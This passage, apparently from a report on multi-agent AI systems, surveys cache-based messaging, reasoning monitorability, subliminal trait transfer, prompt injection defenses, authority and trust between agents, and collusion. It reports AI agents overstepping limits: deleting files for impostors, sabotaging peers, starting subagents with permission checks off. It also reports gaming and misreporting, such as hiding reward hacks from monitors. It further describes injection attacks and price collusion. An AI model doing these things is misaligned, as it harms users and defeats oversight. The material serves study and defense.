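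*KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the shared format on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that it did much worse. Qwen answered 71.6% of questions correctly when it read the text itself, but only 36.2% when it used a Llama cache translated through the shared format. Lee and colleagues' own method trains several translators for each pair of models and chooses among them for each token. It kept 95% of the accuracy that the models reached by reading the text themselves. However, every pair needs its own translators, so the method loses the shared format's main advantage.

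Within one model family, a much simpler translator can be enough. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, use linear regression to predict the receiver's keys and values from the sender's:

Predicted = X · W + b

X holds the sender's keys or values from several layers, and W and b are the numbers that best reproduce the receiver's own cache on 500 sample texts. Finding them takes 47 to 87 minutes for each sender-receiver pair on eight processors. The predicted cache then replaces the receiver's. This can work because W and b are fitted to the receiver's own caches, an approach that Deng and colleagues had excluded from their negative conclusion.

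In four of six pairs, the receiver kept 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy. In the other two, it kept 42% and 44%, but only 11% and 15% after an adjustment for guessing. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. When the sender was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the receiver was one with 70 billion, the receiver kept 94% of its accuracy at choosing sensible endings to short descriptions but only 18% on maths word problems.

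Khare avoids training altogether by mixing the two caches:

Fused = θ × sharer's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

This method requires the two models' caches to have exactly the same shape, as those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B do. With the 8B model as the sharer, the 4B model's accuracy on one science test rose from 78.0% to 86.6%, slightly above the 8B model's own 85.0%. When the 4B model was the sharer, text worked better on all four tests. These scores use the best value of θ for each test, which a user wouldn't know in advance. On another science test, the first token of the answer arrived 12 times sooner than with text, but the complete answer arrived only about 1.5 times sooner.

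Agents mostly need to send each other information that the recipient hasn't read. The original Cache-to-Cache can't do this because it works by matching the tokens of a text both models have read. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) cut the adapter from 956 megabytes to 13 while improving accuracy. They then built a variant that condenses the sender's cache into a fixed-size summary, and tested it by giving each of two models half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 25.3% of the time with the summary and 20.5% with text, and took 94 milliseconds instead of 502. But a model that read all the paragraphs itself scored only 16.8%, so the summary's higher score may partly reflect the adapter's training on questions from the same collection, which could have taught it what form of answer the test expected.

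XKV, Liu and colleagues' method, also works when the models have read different material and come from different families. It beat text on four of five sets of questions and was 6.8 times faster, but its translator needs training. The interface in *LatComm* (2026), a design from October for models of different sizes and families, also needs training. None of these methods works across families without training, so two strangers' agents can't simply start exchanging caches as they can English.

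### Messages that people cannot read

A person who suspects that two agents have misunderstood each other, or are planning something harmful, can read their text messages. Liu calls this readability text's decisive advantage and recommends text wherever people need to review messages or the agents belong to different organisations. Text also takes far less space to store. The 130 billion tokens from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents would take up roughly half a terabyte as text, compared with about 15 petabytes as cache entries, even for a model as small as Qwen3-0.6B.

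How much is hidden from a reviewer depends on what the cache was computed from. In Cache-to-Cache, that is a question people can also read, so only the sharer model's interpretation of it is hidden. In LatentMAS, models pass on intermediate states that never existed as text, so a reviewer has nothing to read in their place.

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere published the best-known argument for readable model reasoning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write down intermediate results because it has a limited number of layers. Models also tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. A complicated harmful plan should therefore leave traces in the text that a person or another model can notice.

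Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning fragile. Reinforcement learning that scores only results does not push models to keep their reasoning in ordinary language, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good could teach them to leave out whatever looks bad. New designs could also move the reasoning into internal states. LatentMAS shows how this might happen in groups of agents by feeding the output of a model's last layer back in as input, which adds steps that each depend on the one before without adding any text. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and deploy them.

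In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning caught 95% of a set of reward hacks in coding tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. When they penalised the agent for thoughts about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

One reply is that readable text can mislead. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions they gave models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes hide information in ordinary-looking text. But using a hint takes hardly any reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to evade a monitor when the task forced them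 to reason in writing. This reply is therefore strongest for tasks that a model can do without writing anything down. The tests of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning suggest that the range of such tasks is growing.

Another reply is that people can partly decode internal states. Researchers train small programs, called probes, to detect one property in a model's internal numbers, such as whether it represents a statement as true. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions in English about another model's internal states. Caches can also be decoded. Fu and colleagues propose that sending caches instead of text could improve privacy, but in 2025 Zhifan Luo and colleagues reconstructed users' inputs from KV caches. This result weakens the privacy argument and is mildly encouraging for oversight, although a model's inputs are easier to recover than its conclusions.

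Decoding tools also make mistakes, and a reviewer has no readable original to check them against. Liu suggests a hybrid in which each cache travels with a short readable statement, and cryptography prevents anyone from changing one without the other. This would prevent tampering in transit, but it can't guarantee that the statement describes the cache accurately.

Text currently looks like the better choice for most agents. In these experiments, caches typically saved at most a second or two per message, which is a modest benefit if it means losing a record that people can read. This could change for large groups of agents inside one company, where the savings add up and every agent can run the same model.

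### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading every word one model sends another sometimes isn't enough to detect what it passes on. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

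Models also passed on harmful traits in this way. A deliberately misaligned model wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, and some of those answers recommended violence.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers were not a code for "owl" that would work on any model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if two models start from the same adjustable values, training one to imitate any output of the other tends to pull all of its values towards the other's, including those behind unrelated traits. They proved a version of this for a single small training step.

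Subliminal learning doesn't let agents communicate secretly, because reading a message doesn't change a model's weights. Models that only saw the number sequences in a prompt didn't pick up the trait. The risk arises when developers train a model on the output of a closely related one, a common practice that DeepSeek also followed with R1. Filtering that output for harmful content may not remove a harmful trait.

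### Do agents invent secret languages?

A widely shared video from February 2025 shows two voice agents arranging a hotel booking by phone. Once they establish that both are AI, they switch from English to rapid beeps. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the demonstration, called GibberLink, at a hackathon and instructed the agents to make this switch. The beeps came from ggwave, an existing open-source program that turns text into sound. Many people took the beeps for a private language, but anyone with the program can turn them back into text, and the video displays the messages in English.

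In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two small programs to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not readable English, so the programs' wording drifted into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The repetition may have served as a crude code for quantities. The researchers changed the training to keep the English readable because they wanted programs that could bargain with people, but news reports claimed that Facebook had shut the programs down in alarm.

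Neither case involved agents deciding to hide something from people. But Korbak and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to cause the same kind of drift that occurred at Facebook, and milder forms of it have appeared in much stronger models. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published excerpts of o3's reasoning in which words such as "overshadow" and "disclaim" appeared where their normal meanings made little sense.

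## Whose messages an agent should believe and obey

Even when a message is in plain English, the agent receiving it has to work out separately whether the message is true and whether the sender has the authority to give it orders. Suppose a subagent reports that a disk is full and tells the orchestrator to delete last year's backups. The disk may well be full, but that doesn't entitle the subagent to order the deletion. Conversely, a company's owner has the authority to order a delivery even if the address turns out to be wrong.

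Both questions are hard for a language model. Ordinary software usually keeps commands apart from data, so a calendar program displays the text of an appointment without executing it. A language model receives both in one sequence of tokens, and the labels marking their sources affect its behavior only because of training, which sometimes fails. Judging whether a message is true is hard because an agent often can't inspect the disk itself. It can only compare reports, and it may have no record of which sources were right before.

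### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose someone sends Maria a calendar invitation for Thursday and writes in the description that any assistant reading it should forward her recent emails to the sender. Maria asks her assistant what she is doing on Thursday. The assistant opens the invitation, treats the sentence as an instruction and forwards the emails.

This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent follows as if it came from its principal. It is an example of an older problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its own permissions on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a folder containing billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the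 billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Maria's assistant is allowed to read her email and send email, so every access check succeeds, but none of them shows who wanted the emails sent.

The sender doesn't need to know anything about Maria. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same text to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one. Since copies of a model tend to behave alike, a text that works on one assistant may work on many.

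### How often injection succeeds

The security company Gray Swan tests models with 1,804 prompt injections from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

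Such figures depend heavily on which attacks are used. In July The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. By September Gray Swan's test had more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the success rate against the same model was 4.8%.

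Tests with fixed attacks also reveal little about how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan therefore trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer Claude models. The table shows results for models with reasoning switched on. The "safeguards" are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

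| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but much worse on the second test, so neither test alone is enough to rank the models. The second test is deliberately harsh, since a real attacker seldom knows the exact task in advance and would probably attract attention by making 200 attempts. The safeguards cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters but left almost half of the scenarios open to a persistent attacker.

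OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive through a tool. Maria's calendar invitation is an indirect attack, the kind that agents can meet whenever they read mail or web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of the newer GPT-6 Sol, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded. All of these rates are per attempt in the companies' own test environments, so they don't measure the chance that a particular user's agent will be hijacked.

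### The lying scout and the hidden facts

A false message can do harm without giving any orders. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scouts, each of which reported on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

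The researchers compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Because the listener had no warning, the test measured both whether a model would become suspicious unprompted and whether it could identify a liar. Anthropic says every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that the models aren't disposed to act on this without prompting.

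In the second test, described earlier, groups often chose the worse of two options because only one member knew each decisive fact. Human groups fail in the same way. People talk about what everyone already knows, and someone who knows a fact the others don't either never mentions it or stops bringing it up once the others seem to agree.

It would be natural to fix the first failure by making agents more suspicious, but this makes the second one worse. Suppose three facts that all four agents know favour candidate A, and each agent also knows one private fact in favour of candidate B. All the facts count equally, so B should win by four to three. Each agent gives full weight to its own fact and to the shared ones, but multiplies a colleague's unconfirmed fact by a trust factor w between 0 and 1. Its scores are then:

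A = 3

B = 1 + 3w

B wins only if w, the weight the agents give to unconfirmed reports, is greater than two thirds. If w is one half, B scores 2.5 and all four agents vote for the wrong candidate, even though they all told the truth and shared everything they knew.

Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical can't fix both problems. But an agent could tell the two situations apart, because the lying scout's reports contradict other reports, while a private fact is only unconfirmed. An agent that distrusts contradicted sources and asks for evidence when a report is only unconfirmed could do well on both tests. Mythos 5 was the best model on each, so one model can evidently have both skills. The strategy fails when a liar is the only source on a subject, because then nothing contradicts the lie.

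### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied authority in a live setting in February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, a lasting memory and tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own standing instructions. Each had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it.

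For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Most of the researchers were not the agents' owners and so had no right to command them, but the agents did most of what they asked as long as it didn't look harmful. The agents listed and moved files for people their owners had never mentioned. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

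Ash also gave in to pressure and impersonation. After Ash had named a researcher in a public post, the researcher complained and rejected one remedy after another until Ash agreed to leave the server. When Ash's owner told it to stay, it immediately agreed to that instead. In one conversation, Ash detected an impostor posing as its owner. In a new conversation, without the history of the first, it accepted the impostor and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. After the two weeks, an impostor also got Ash to email a fabricated accusation against a named person to all its contacts.

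In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules kept in a document that the researcher could still edit. Ash followed harmful rules that the researcher added later about half the time, and the researcher eventually got it to comply in every case by rewording them. Ash removed people from the server and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

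The study has much less evidence of agents obeying other agents. At a researcher's request, two agents kept replying to each other for about an hour. In a more encouraging case, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that someone's requests looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would refuse them in future. The researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted. Clearer cases of agents taking orders from other agents came in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

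The agents also refused many requests. One rejected more than 14 variations on a false claim of special authority, and another wouldn't forge an email's sender. But some refusals rested on poor reasoning. A researcher told two agents, Doug and Mira, that the researcher was their owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents checked this by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They then took their agreement with each other as confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

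Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether such failures happen, which takes only one example, and didn't estimate how often they do. They tried some attacks repeatedly before one worked, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. The study also can't show which model is safer, because different people tried different things on differently configured agents. The researchers didn't follow OpenClaw's own security advice, which is that its agents are not meant for several users and that strangers shouldn't be able to message them directly. A company that followed this advice would avoid some of these failures, but an agent that handles its owner's email would still receive messages from strangers.

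### Ranking the sources of instructions

One remedy is to train models to more reliably respect the ranking of system, developer and user, with text from tools at the bottom. If Maria's invitation contains a request for her emails, the assistant should treat the request as information about the invitation.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions from sources of different rank. Its score for following the right instruction rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when system and user conflicted, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when developer and user did. It stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer. The training left scores on science and mathematics tests almost unchanged, but it lowered the model's win rate against the older o1 in ordinary conversation from 71% to 66%.

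Models learn this ranking as a habit, so it makes injections succeed less often but can't guarantee that they fail. It can also be too strict, since people sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list emailed by a manager. The label on a piece of text shows only how the text reached the model. If an orchestrator copies a sentence from a web page into its instructions to a subagent, the sentence gets the same rank as a user's request.

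### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on the structure of the system instead of the model's judgement. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send her colleague Tom a summary of Thursday's meetings:

1. A planning model sees Maria's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the calendar's contents. It writes a short program that fetches the events, has them summarised and emails the summary to Tom.
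2. A second, quarantined model reads the events and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against security rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to see it.

The text in the invitation can't add a step that forwards Maria's emails, because the program was complete before any model read the invitation. CaMeL stops text without authority from giving the agent instructions, but it doesn't check whether the text is true, so false information can still reach the summary. If the invitation falsely says that the meeting has moved to Friday, Tom will receive the false date.

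The protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group in which an orchestrator got information about job applicants from a database agent and had a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database, and both the database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

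Multi-CaMeL divides every request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and data, which it can't. The software rejects any request in which the instructions depend on a tool's output.

The tests covered five models, with 949 injected tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, though stronger attacks might have worked.

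Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the total loss was about 14 points. The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data, so it needs an exact description of what every tool returns, and it can't change its approach after reading something unexpected. The lower success rate is hard to justify for an agent that summarises news, but it may be acceptable for one that can transfer a company's money.

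### Passing on narrow permissions

A developer can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. When an agent delegates a job, it should pass on only the permissions that it holds and that the job requires:

Subagent's permissions ⊆ delegating agent's permissions ∩ permissions the job needs

Suppose Maria lets her assistant read her email and spend up to €500, and the assistant delegates buying a train ticket to a subagent. The subagent might be allowed to spend up to €60 with one railway company before six o'clock, but not to read her email. If a web page hijacks the subagent, the subagent can waste €60 on the wrong ticket, but it can't reveal her emails. These limits also address the confused deputy problem, because the subagent has no permissions to misuse beyond those issued for this request.

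Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline that Shapira and colleagues cite, applies a similar idea to single agents. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The assistant that forwarded Maria's emails had all three, but so does any assistant that answers email by itself, which many people want.

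Narrow permissions also require somebody to predict what a job will need. If the ticket costs €64, the subagent has to ask, and a user who gets many such questions may start approving them without checking. The harness has to enforce the limits, because a model might not follow them. In its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases where the model overstated what the user had authorised, and very rare cases where it started subagents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. It was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

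### Identity and reputation

Ash accepted an impostor because it relied on a displayed name and a familiar tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving an agent its owner's permanent Discord account number, which would help on Discord but not on other services. Cryptographic signatures, like those on A2A's agent cards, can work on more services. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST announced an AI agent standards initiative whose priorities include identity, authorisation and security.

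A signature can prove that a message came from the airline's agent, but that agent may be mistaken or hijacked, and being the airline's agent gives it no right to read Maria's email. Strict checks can also lock out an agent's rightful owner. Doug refused to consider any proof of identity offered by the person claiming to be its owner. This was sound reasoning against an impostor, but it would have left a real owner who had lost an account with no way to regain access.

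Knowing who sent a message is more useful for judging its truth when agents can remember how that source behaved before. Anthropic notes that people rely on reputation, courts and peer review to discourage lies without ignoring lone witnesses, while agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A reputation system would need lasting identities, so that a dishonest agent couldn't start again under a new name, and some way to give honest newcomers a chance.

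Records of reputation can also be wrong. Early in the study, a researcher told Ash a made-up password in confidence, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash couldn't delete the email, so it wiped its own mail program instead, and later described this on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

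## Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

An agent can believe the right messages, obey the right people and still do harm as part of a group. Ten agents that each respect a €1,000 spending limit can together spend €10,000, even if the account holds only €5,000. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The paper covers agents that a single organisation sets up and controls, so the claim doesn't depend on rivals or attackers.

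Some properties of individual agents carry over to the group. If no agent ever deletes a file, the group never deletes one. Properties are less likely to carry over if they depend on totals, on how actions combine or on what agents expect of one another. A group may also do something that no member would knowingly do alone. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers divided their work into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

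The word "safe" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an agent behaved well when tested alone, or that it would behave well in any situation. It is fairly easy to show that agents that pass tests alone can misbehave together, because other agents create situations the tests left out. It is harder to show that agents can each act reasonably and still produce a bad result.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

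- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal but fail to work together.
- Conflict: the agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where people want them to compete or work independently.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are incompatible with the result people want.

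### Miscoordination in a job queue

Agents can miscoordinate when they follow different rules, even when each rule would work if everybody followed it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

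Copies of one model can fail as a group by all doing the same thing when they need to take turns. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A single agent that sends 30 requests a second does little harm. A system that can handle 100 requests a second can serve three such agents, but twenty would send it 600. Each agent then has a reason to send requests even more often, and an agent that slows down alone only falls behind. The queue is a miscoordination problem if all the agents want as many jobs as possible to get through, and a conflict over a shared resource if each cares only about its own jobs. Anthropic's description fits both readings.

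Engineers solved a similar problem in early computer networks by having each machine wait a random time after a failed attempt, and longer after each further failure. The random wait makes identical machines behave differently. The queue could also limit each agent's requests. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to cooperate.

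Similar agents can fail to cooperate, although in theory their similarity should sometimes help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that a player facing a copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of the game in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy, as Hofstadter would predict, but that strategy led them all to betray one another at the same moment.

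### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based its test of conflict on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model, each on its own machine, had to translate a Python program on a fourth machine into another language. Each copy had a different target language and had no information about the other copies. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, giving the agents four hours.

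When agents found their work undone, those running on every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, rather than that a colleague had different instructions. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time.

Anthropic distinguished three ways for a run to end: by force, when one agent shut the others out; by passivity, when all but one refused to keep fighting; and by truce, when all three agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in.

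The 98% describes how the runs ended, so it can miss bad behaviour during them. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. On a company's real systems, the damage could occur before any truce. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

Agents can reach a truce without giving their users what they wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. No user had authorised a contest, so asking the users would have been safer.

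Each instruction in this test was harmless, and an agent working alone would presumably have just translated the program, so testing the agents separately would have missed the problem. But an agent that locks a stranger out of a shared machine is misbehaving as an individual, and better training could correct that. The test therefore doesn't show that agents that behave well in every situation can form a bad group.

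### High prices without an agreement

Pricing is a closer example, because each agent can do just what its owner asked while customers pay more as a result. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent maximising its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. In the simplest version, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting one another until the price is close to cost.

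When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

A textbook calculation shows why a high price can last. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of M in each round at the high price. The discount factor δ is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth to a seller now, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1. If everyone keeps the price high, each seller's profits are worth M/n in the first round, δ × M/n in the second and so on, which adds up to (M/n)/(1 − δ). A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of M once. Assume that the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, so that it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least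 as profitable if:

(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. If M is 90 and δ is 0.9, each of three sellers can expect 300 from keeping the price high and 90 from undercutting. Each of eight sellers can expect only 112.50 from keeping the price high and the same 90 from undercutting, so undercutting is much more tempting.

To arrive at a high price in the first place, sellers also have to settle on the same one and expect the others to punish undercutting, which people often can't do without talking. Copies of one model may manage it because they tend to choose the same price from the same information, and each can predict the others' reactions fairly well from its own.

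That can't be the whole explanation, though. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) gave sellers models from different companies and found that mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion, which depended instead on how prone each model was to collude.

Other differences between sellers matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

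| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The fall from three sellers to five fits the textbook idea that collusion gets harder with more sellers, although the exact threshold applies only if the cheapest seller takes every customer. But Anthropic saw collusion in games with up to eight sellers, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices stayed high in winner-takes-all markets, where older pricing algorithms typically ended up competing. The number of sellers alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether agents will collude.

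Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. That software was much simpler than a language model.

An agent that secretly agrees with others on minimum prices is misbehaving individually, since this is illegal in most countries. Matching a public price is usually legal, but customers may pay just as much as they would under a secret agreement. Collusion would also be a problem outside markets. Hammond and colleagues point out that several proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking or competing with another, and these proposals may fail if the systems cooperate.

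### Agents that won't wait for approval

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove a related result about human control. They call an agent corrigible if it would rather let a person approve or stop its action than go ahead by itself or switch itself off. Earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent might prefer to wait for the person's decision if it is unsure whether its action would help and expects the person to judge well, because waiting keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones.

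People make mistakes, so the preference has limits. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how random the person's choices are. The agent is correctable if:

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

It stops waiting if it is too confident or considers the person too unreliable.

Two correctable agents can still lead each other to act. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's:

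| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so A is correctable on its own, and so is B. Both do best if they both wait. But if A expects B to act, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. B has the same payoffs, so both may act without approval because each expects the other to.

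In the published version's main example, the only stable outcome is for both agents to act. Two agents run advertising campaigns for the same manager, and each is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. If one agent is switched off, the other expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. With both agents present, an agent that waits risks the manager running only the other's campaign. The first agent does better by launching even if the second waits, and then the second does better by launching too. Their expected payoffs are then −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

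Correctability carries over to a group of any size when the values of the agents' actions simply add up. A small interaction between those values can be enough to prevent this. If σ and β are both 1, an agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent with a μ of 0.4 waits when it is alone, but not if another agent's action makes its own action worth 0.15 more.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, don't change their beliefs, and have a single overseer who sometimes chooses badly. Agrawal and colleagues say that relaxing these assumptions could make the problem better or worse. For example, agents that can talk might agree to wait. The proof also assumes that the agents can act without approval, so the result doesn't apply if the harness blocks every unapproved action. And it describes idealised agents that weigh payoffs,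 whereas a language model might have learned in training to wait whatever the payoffs.

### How bad behaviour spreads

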